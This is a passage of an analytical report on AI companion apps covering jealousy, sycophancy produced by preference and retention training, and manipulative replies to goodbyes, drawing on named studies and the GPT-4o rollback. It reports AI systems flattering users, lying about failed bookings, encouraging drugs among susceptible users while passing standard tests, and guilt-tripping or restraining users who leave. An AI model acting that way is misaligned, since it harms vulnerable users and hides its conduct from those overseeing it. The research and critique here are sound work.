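*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the most detailed account of jealousy from the user's side. Chen and Hiniker interviewed sixteen people from seven countries who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion that began when they were 18 to 25. They recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by writing to people who had posted publicly about their experiences. The interviews lasted 66 minutes on average.

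Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats. Each pasted screenshots into an online board with thirteen prompts about key moments, such as a bedtime conversation. The researchers then looked for recurring themes in the interviews and excerpts.

One woman who used the app Maoxiang told her AI companion every morning that she loved him. He kept asking whether she really did or was only there because he met some need of hers, and her assurances never convinced him. In a role-play where he was a professor and she was trying to follow his lecture, he fixated on the male student beside her. She found him unreasonable, but also thought he might need companionship more than she did.

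Another participant told her Character.AI companion about her real boyfriend, and the companion asked why she had another man. To placate the software, she began to misdescribe her relationship in a small way, calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend", which got a slightly better response. When she travelled to her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with a person and not with him, which she disliked.

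In the worst case, also on Character.AI, a woman began a relationship with a character whom another user had modelled on a mentally ill man in a novel. She did not know the book, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he called her an idiot and told her to change out of a dress before a party. When she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. The threat frightened her, and she told the researchers she was scared to try another AI relationship.

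Some participants linked such quarrels to how the apps make money. One woman's companion on the app BIMOBIMO would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. The company earns money from these quarrels but may not have planned them, since any long conversation would reach the same limit.

These cases partly rebut the consumer-demand defence, because people get jealousy they did not ask for and may not be able to stop it by asking. The cases don't justify a ban on possessive characters. The woman who met the character from the novel might have avoided him if the app had described him accurately, and a reliable way to turn off the jealousy would have helped the other two. The defence is much stronger when a character is clearly labelled and users can reliably turn the jealousy off.

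The study can't show how common any of this is. Sixteen people is a small sample, and those who post about their companions or volunteer for an interview may have had unusually intense relationships. Participants also chose which excerpts to share, in response to prompts about memorable moments. The woman with the real boyfriend shared no excerpts, so her account depends on her memory.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems "are designed to hold onto their users" and coin the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that exploit people's impulse to form and maintain relationships. But their evidence describes what the companions said and did, which only weakly supports a claim about design. A user created the suicidal character, so the company only provided the tool and let the threat through. Five participants used only general-purpose assistants (ChatGPT, Claude,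 Gemini or DeepSeek), and a sixth used Grok. When a student said he was tired of studying, his ChatGPT companion wondered whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. He may have asked for such a persona, or the model may have produced the worry unprompted. Either way, the reply is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted its assistant to sound needy.

### Jealousy that nobody ordered

Knox and colleagues treat jealousy as part of a broader trait, "high attachment anxiety", which covers excessive neediness, manipulation when the user spends time with others, and hostility when the user seems unavailable. They offer several hypotheses about its causes but test none of them. Companies may train or tune companions to maximise engagement, and may be in too much of a hurry to test how attachment develops. Designers may want a character with believable feelings, and users may choose insecure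 or controlling characters. Companions may also pick up jealousy from their training text, where it is common in both online forums and fiction.

Their main example is a February 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Roose mentioned that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. The chatbot replied that he was not happily married, that the dinner had been boring, and that he was in love with the chatbot. Microsoft was selling a search engine and had no obvious commercial reason to want this reply. The reply is also a series of nearly identical sentences, which looks more like a model continuing a pattern than a tactic for keeping a customer.

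The Bing case makes it plausible that a model can produce a jealous scene without being instructed to, but it doesn't show that companion apps get their jealousy this way. A company that tells a model to play a girlfriend should expect some jealousy from the model's training, and has to decide whether to suppress it, ignore it or, as xAI did, write instructions that increase it.

### Separating the explanations

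An experiment could measure how much jealousy the instruction adds. Researchers would give one model Ani's full prompt in one condition and the same prompt without the jealousy lines in another. They would send both versions the same messages, such as "I'm having dinner with a friend tonight" or "I'm married", many times, because a model's replies vary between runs. People who did not know which version wrote each reply would then mark it as jealous or not.

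Suppose that 80% of replies were jealous with the instruction and 15% without it. The instruction would then account for a difference of 65 percentage points. With 200 independent replies in each condition, the standard error of that difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 3.8 points, so the true effect would probably be between 58 and 72 points. If the two rates were nearly equal, the instruction would have little effect, and inherited or selected jealousy would be the better explanation.

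Explaining the remaining 15% would require further test conditions. Ani's prompt also calls her codependent and crazy in love, which may imply jealousy even without the word, so the researchers should test removing those phrases separately. A prompt with only the sentence "you are the user's girlfriend" would show how much jealousy comes from the role alone. To separate inherited from selected jealousy, they would have to compare the model before and after its training on ratings or engagement, and usually only the developer has both versions.

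Knox and colleagues call for experiments on their proposed causes, but neither they nor Chen and Hiniker ran this comparison. Even a clear result would not establish the motive, because it would show how the jealousy lines affect Ani's replies, not how they affect xAI's revenue. To measure the effect on revenue, the company would need an A/B test that followed users for weeks. xAI may well have had the means to run one, since the settings in cyoungberg's file include a field for a group and give the user ID as the type of identifier, as is often the case in software that serves different versions to different people.

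## Flattery produced by training on ratings and retention

xAI made its companion Ani jealous by writing an instruction, but a chatbot can learn to flatter without one. It can learn this from people's ratings of its replies, or from records of how long they keep talking, while its makers believe they are training it to be helpful.

### How ratings turn into flattery

In preference training, developers fit a reward model to many thousands of people's choices between pairs of replies. The model gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores is fitted to match how often people chose one reply over the other. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the replies' scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 0.3 gives about 57%. Developers then train the chatbot towards high scores, with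 a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a user shows Juno, the invented companion, a short story and asks whether it is ready for a publisher. A candid reply praises the opening and explains why the ending fails. A flattering reply calls the story brilliant and urges him to send it tonight. Let the score be:

reward = quality + w × approval

A reply's score is its quality plus w times its approval, where quality is how good the advice is, approval is how pleased it leaves the user, and w is how much approval counts. A candid reply with a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.4 scores 0.8 + 0.4w. A flattering reply with a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9 scores 0.6 + 0.9w, which is higher when w is greater than 0.4.

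Nobody has to set w at that level. If raters like to be pleased, their choices already imply some value of w, and the reward model will reproduce it. A company can also raise w by mixing in another signal, such as thumbs-up clicks.

The weight determines whether training increases flattery, and the strength of the training affects the size of the increase. Under the usual method, the ideal result is to multiply each reply's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the training, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The table assumes that Juno flattered 20% of the time before training.

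| Weight w | Raters who prefer the flattering reply | Flattery after mild training (β = 5) | Flattery after strong training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47.5% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 52.5% | 29% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 53% | 83% |

At w = 0.6, the raters are almost evenly split, yet strong preference training doubles the flattery. At w = 0.2, the same training reduces it, so preference training does not necessarily make a chatbot more flattering.

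The technical name for this kind of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that it increases agreement with a user's mistake if, among the replies the model would already have given, those that agree tend to earn higher rewards. A model that almost never agrees with mistakes changes little, because there is hardly any agreement to amplify. Training may also fail to increase agreement even when raters prefer the agreeing reply in most comparisons, because a few overwhelming rejections can outweigh many narrow wins.

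To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot draft several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Increasing the number of drafts made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the rest. Reward models may score flattery higher more often when there is no checkable answer, as with a short story, but the experiment didn't cover such cases.

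Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because people tend to reward agreement with their own beliefs. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from users are a riskier training signal than the judgements of paid raters. Companion apps have little reason to pay raters when they already have many users who can rate answers.

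Their proposed fix is to penalise every reply that agrees with a mistake. In Juno's case, with w at 1, a penalty of 0.3 on flattering replies would hold flattery at its original 20%. This is very close to the safeguard term LeCun had in mind in 2019. The mathematics is easy, but building a program that recognises flattery is hard. Agreement is often implicit, and if the program misses some kinds of flattery, training will push the chatbot towards them.

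### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it too flattering. Within days, OpenAI published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

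Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also A/B tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before launch thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it. The company decided to release the update because those users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

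OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model praised users excessively and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and this took about a day.

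*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports what the company had known about return visits. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and the one that stood out in the A/B test was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI's second post lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests record, but doesn't mention that HH did well on return visits.

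The accounts also differ on whether anyone raised sycophancy before the launch. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was left out of the formal test results, but the employees' account makes it much harder for OpenAI to claim it didn't know about the problem.

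### When OpenAI's flattery became a choice

The flattery began as a trait selected by training. OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal on purpose, but there is no sign that anyone wanted the chatbot to flatter people. The risk was already known, however. In 2021 a researcher had described models that seek human approval, and in 2022 Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

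Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had identified HH's flattery before its release. If the team in charge of tone had named the problem and managers gave more weight to the A/B results, the managers knowingly kept the flattery, if only for a few days. If testers had reported only a vague unease, the release looks more like carelessness.

The rollback is a clearer case of OpenAI knowingly keeping a flattering chatbot. At the end of April, the company replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, for hundreds of millions of users. After the HH episode, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI restored it anyway because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

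GG's flattery came in the same model as better coding, and retention was not the reported motive. Separating the flattery from the better coding would have taken further work, which counts against the idea that flaws are easy to remove. A new system prompt removed much of HH's flattery overnight, but OpenAI did not make a less validating model the default until GPT-5 arrived in August.

LeCun could still point out that OpenAI withdrew HH within days although it did better on return visits. That is real evidence that companies correct mistakes even when doing so hurts them. The evidence is weaker because keeping the update would have hurt OpenAI too, since ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it and were mocking it in public. The pressure for return visits also continued. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message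 linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's defence is that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but OpenAI can't tell from return visits alone whether usefulness or flattery brought people back.

### Chai's training for engagement

Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, declared engagement its goal and published its method. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes a chatbot built on GPT-J, a very small model by today's standards. The researchers first trained it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

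The reward model estimated the chance that the user would keep talking, given the recent conversation and a candidate reply. It was trained on 50 million partial conversations from the app's logs, so it needed no paid raters. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. A stricter version required at least two further messages. Another reward model predicted whether the user would press the button that asks for a different reply.

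For every message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This left the chatbot itself unchanged, but it can greatly change the replies users see. If Juno flatters in 20% of her drafts and flattery always scores highest, a user will receive a flattering reply 59% of the time with four drafts (1 − 0.8⁴) and 97% with sixteen.

Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models on new users for thirty days, comparing each with the same chatbot without a reward model. All the changes below are relative, so a 30% rise in retention would mean, for example, that 13 users in 100 were still active on day 30 instead of 10.

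| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows may be chance, but the first row does seem lower. This fits a flat monthly fee, under which a company earns more when customers stay subscribed than when they talk more. In other tests, generating sixteen drafts of each reply made conversations about 14% longer than generating four, but cost four times as much. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and Chai settled on four drafts.

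Users' star ratings were much less useful. Users gave the top mark to 84% of the messages they rated, so the ratings contained little information. A reward model that predicted top marks had no clear effect on conversation length. A company that wants engagement therefore has a reason to learn more from what users do than from what they say they like.

The published paper is rough, with "X%" in place of some results, but its main experiment was large and randomised. It is good evidence that a companion company could raise retention by training for engagement. It isn't evidence about flattery itself, because the team didn't measure what kinds of reply the reward model favoured. The favoured replies may have been funnier, more erotic, more flattering or just better written. Chai chose the goal openly and let the data determine the means, so it didn't need to know which of these qualities worked.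 Any emotional trait that the system favoured would therefore have been a selected trait serving a deliberate commercial aim.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Chai's method could only pick from replies the chatbot already produced. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines the effects of repeatedly training a chatbot itself on user feedback. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users gave the replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what the users liked.

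The chatbot's behaviour became much worse within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or use violence. When a technical error caused a flight booking to fail, it told the user the booking had gone through. It learned to agree with political views, however extreme.

Most people would presumably give a thumbs-down to a therapist who recommends drugs, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations approve of harmful encouragement. A chatbot would then earn the highest reward by encouraging only those users. The simulated users' background information contained clues about who was susceptible, for example that someone was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model used these clues to encourage the susceptible users and gave everyone else sensible advice. The effect also appeared when the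 background didn't describe these users as gullible.

This matters for companion apps because a character that remembers months of conversation has far more clues about who is easily influenced than a few lines of background would provide. Averages can also hide targeted flattery from a company. HH flattered nearly everybody, and users noticed within two days. If it had flattered only the 2% who were most easily influenced, the A/B test would have looked just as good and there might have been no public complaint. In the experiment, the model that targeted the 2% scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

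Two fixes only partly worked. The researchers mixed in safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips.

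The study shows what this kind of training can do in a simulation built to reward bad behaviour, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough for a model to learn such behaviour. Their 2% result supports this, but the therapy conversations lasted only one exchange and the largest model had only 27 billion parameters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Those cases make it more plausible that a susceptible minority exists, but they don't show that ChatGPT had learned to target particular users.

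### What flattery does to users

Companies have a commercial incentive to build in flattery only if it brings users back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on this. The researchers first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

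The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by half a point, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

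People nevertheless preferred the flattering models. They rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the models more, and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect on people's judgement did not change significantly when they made the replies friendlier in tone or told participants that a human had written them. Labelling a companion as an AI would therefore probably not protect its users from flattery.

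The comparison model disapproved of the user, because the team found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the 13% may therefore come from people avoiding criticism rather than seeking praise. Participants also said only that they intended to return after a single session, and the researchers didn't observe whether they did. The HH test partly fills that gap because it recorded actual return visits, though the size of the increase is not public. Together, the experiments and the HH test make a fairly strong case that flattery brings users back in the short run. OpenAI promised in its first post to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which assumes that users eventually tire of flattery. They may, but neither the experiments nor the A/B test lasted long enough to tell.

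### Flattery as a side effect of warmth

A company can also train a model to flatter without rewarding approval. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

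The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right.

Warmth itself seems to be responsible. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that a model that learns to write like a kind person also learns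 to tell white lies.

Their finding fits with the result that a friendly tone didn't make flattery more persuasive. A warm style causes trouble by changing what the model says, and people believe the flattering content whatever the tone. Companion companies can't easily avoid this problem, because warmth is a large part of what their customers want. Instructing a model to be warm in the system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. A company could therefore tell its companion to "be caring" and unintentionally make it agree with users' mistakes.

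The test questions were factual, and few people ask a companion AI for medical facts, so the size of the effect in real companion conversations is unknown. The researchers leave open whether better training, for instance on examples of how skilled therapists disagree with their clients, could make a model both warm and honest.

### How flattering the models of 2026 are

Whether training on ratings and retention produces flattery depends on what one measures. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests separately whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, repeats the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image. A chatbot can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

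*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the broadest recent survey, covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers used another model to count the supporting and opposing considerations in each model's first reply. All 102 gave more support than opposition, and on average every model agreed with people and flattered them. There was no trend over time. Some of this support may be deserved, since people often have sensible ideas, so the count is a better measure of which way the models lean than of how excessive their support is.

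Google's models show a similar lack of progress. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used prompts designed to provoke sycophancy and scored 8,830 replies from three generations of Gemini on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43, the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, and the generation between them did distinctly worse. Whether a model refused or complied with a request explained only 29% of the variation in its sycophancy score. A company that checks only for refusals before launch could therefore miss most of the flattery.

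Simple tests may also understate how sycophantic models are. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano almost never gave sycophantic answers to basic test questions. But on ten open-ended requests for personal advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for human advisers. Prompting the model to reason in a different way lowered its rate to 30%. Ten requests are far too few for a reliable figure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the scoring, but the result suggests that companies have been more successful at stopping models from endorsing false facts than at stopping them from telling people what they want to hear about themselves.

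These measurements all come from general-purpose models without a companion persona. A model prompted to play a character who adores the user would probably score worse, since just instructing models to be warm made them do worse in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

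## How companions build attachment and delay goodbyes

Attachment is an emotional bond in which the user turns to the companion for comfort and is distressed at losing it. For an app that charges by the month, attachment is probably worth more than praise, because users can get praise from any chatbot but can't as easily replace a particular character they are attached to.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a Harvard Business School working paper, explains these bonds with attachment theory. Psychologists developed the theory to describe infants and the adults who look after them, and later extended it to partners, pets and celebrities. They look for four markers of attachment: a person tries to stay close to the other, suffers when they are apart, seeks the other out for comfort, and gains enough confidence from the bond to go off and do other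 things. They call the last marker a secure base.

### How the bond forms

According to attachment theory, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarises it, people become attached to someone who seems safe and reliable. A chatbot is reliable in this sense because it answers at any hour, for little or no money. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to their companions every day. Some kept the app open while they worked, and others made it part of their bedtime routine. He also compares companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people, relying on his own judgement rather than on measurements. A partner may be understanding but is sometimes asleep or cross, and a favourite object is always there but never answers. In his view, only an AI companion is always available, responds, seems to understand, approves, doesn't judge and appears to need care.

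The relationship also has no natural end, which Knox and colleagues count as a harmful trait in itself. Human relationships can end when friends move away or couples separate, but a character stays available for as long as the company runs it.

Memory may do less to build attachment than the apps' promises of "infinite" memory suggest. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, lists perfect recall among the traits that make companions comforting and likely to foster dependency. But *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which memory had little effect on how attached participants became. Those whose chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for a chatbot without access to past chats. One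 reason for the small effect on attachment may be that a warm chatbot seems to know its user even without memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warmer version found it 13 points more personalised. Memory may matter more after a year than after a month.

The Trinity College audit found that companions declare closeness early. This lets the user skip the months two people usually take to find out whether they like each other. But Kirk and colleagues found that attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot and lower with the most intense one.

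People usually grow closer by confiding in each other. A companion can imitate this by inventing a childhood or a fear, but what the user shares in return is real. People seem to need little encouragement to share. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, even though some of them had a deliberately cold chatbot. The relationship-seeking versions added only about 2.5 points.

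Confiding may not help the user much. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports a study in Nature Human Behaviour in which the users who confided most in their companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. But unhappy people have more to confide, so the link doesn't show that confiding made them unhappy.

### Whether this is really attachment

De Freitas and his co-authors asked Replika users how close they felt to their companion and to the people in their lives. Users felt closer to the companion than to colleagues and close friends, and only a close family member ranked higher. ChatGPT users ranked their chatbot below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character or car, though less than a pet. They did not expect to be much more disappointed, which suggests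 they were imagining grief rather than annoyance at losing a good product. The Replika users had chosen to keep using it, so the results are weak evidence about people who tried it and left.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more sceptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which covered 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but found that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. They place users along a wide spectrum of involvement.

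Part of the disagreement is about what counts as attachment. De Freitas finds all four markers in companion use but concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. There is reasonably good evidence that some devoted users seek comfort from a companion and would be distressed to lose it, and those two markers are enough to matter to a company that charges them every month.

### Being needed

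The Tamagotchi, a toy released in 1996, was a plastic egg with a small screen showing a simple creature that died if its owner neglected it. Karpas (2026) recalls in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that children and adults knew the creature was not alive but wanted to look after it anyway. A companion chatbot can ask for care in much more convincing language. The young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed described companions that claimed to need them.

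Attachment theory distinguishes the system that makes people seek comfort when they are distressed from the one that makes them look after others in distress. De Freitas argues that companion apps can engage both in the same user. A person who closes the app then gives up a source of comfort and abandons a character that seems to be suffering. He calls the second effect caregiving-system capture.

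Being needed could bind a user as strongly as being comforted. A user who feels fine has less use for comfort, so a purely comforting companion should matter less to him on good days. But a character that claims to be lonely gives him a reason to open the app even when he feels fine and wants nothing from it, and makes him feel responsible if he stays away. De Freitas thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible because they have fewer others to care for. He also worries about adolescents, whose sensitivity to other people develops before their impulse control.

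The usual explanation for why companions might displace human relationships is that a chatbot satisfies the need for company or is easier to deal with than people are. If De Freitas is right, this could also happen because users give the character care that would otherwise have gone to friends or family. This is still a prediction, which he proposes to test by checking whether people who feel responsible for their companion withdraw from others, even after accounting for how much comfort they seek from it.

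### What companions reply to a goodbye

A user who says goodbye tells the app that he is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp measured how often users do this by searching conversation logs for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The figure was 11.8% in an earlier study in which people talked to a companion every day for a week. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and on some services more than half of them did.

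The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a character and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed on almost all of them. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but GPT-4o sent the farewells, not human users.

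PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish gave none.

These counts total 374 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps, or 37.4%. The 43% in the paper's abstract is left over from an earlier version and doesn't match these counts. In a talk on the same research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) gave the rate as over one-third. The 37.4% figure is therefore the better one to use. With Flourish included, it would be 31%.

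The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the character does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Claims that leaving will hurt it | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
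| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user needs permission to leave | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | Continues with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

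The tactics differ a lot in seriousness. The mildest was also the most common, and a friend might say something like it ("You're leaving already?") when someone gets up from dinner. Emotional neglect and restraint are harder to excuse, and together they appeared in at most 13% of the five apps' replies. The headline figure applies only when somebody says goodbye. If users of these apps say goodbye as often as the people in the logs, a manipulative farewell would come up in roughly 4–9% of conversations, or one to three times a month for someone who chats once a day.

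### What the replies do to people

To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each talked to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, for 15 minutes and then sent a ready-made farewell. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit. The researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

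Another experiment measured how the tactics might hurt a company. 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read a short exchange that ended with either one of the same manipulative lines or a neutral reply. They then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, on scales from 0 to 100. The table combines the two experiments.

| Jessie's reply | Time stayed after the goodbye | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to speak badly of it |
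|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the polite one. The largest effect was the rise in messages after Jessie hinted at one more thing to say, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as a 14-fold increase. The ratio is so large because people who got a polite goodbye sent hardly any messages. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds of chat.

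The researchers asked participants about enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger, and tested which of these could account for the extra activity. Enjoyment didn't explain it, but curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, which people answered by asking what Jessie wanted to say. Anger was associated with more messages and more words after all five manipulative replies, but not with more time, probably because people replied quickly and left. One participant wrote "Are you threatening me?" after Jessie grabbed the participant's arm.

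Politeness also mattered. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant answered the manipulative reply. About 43% of them answered courteously, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person offered to come back after 8 p.m. even though Jessie had tried to restrain them.

Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The length made no difference to the hint's effect, so it can evidently arouse curiosity without an established relationship. De Freitas concludes that nobody should feel immune.

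These results don't yet support De Freitas's theory that appeals for care hold people especially well. "I need you" prolonged the conversation least of the five replies, and guilt explained none of its effect. His working paper cites the farewell study as direct evidence that apps exploit caregiving, but the study shows only that apps make such appeals and that the appeals have some effect. A 15-minute acquaintance is a poor test, though, since few people feel they owe a stranger anything. De Freitas predicts that appeals for care will work better on people who are already attached. The experiment on conversation length didn't test this, because it used only the hint. A new experiment could let one group build a relationship with the character for several weeks before the goodbye.

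### Whether delaying a goodbye pays

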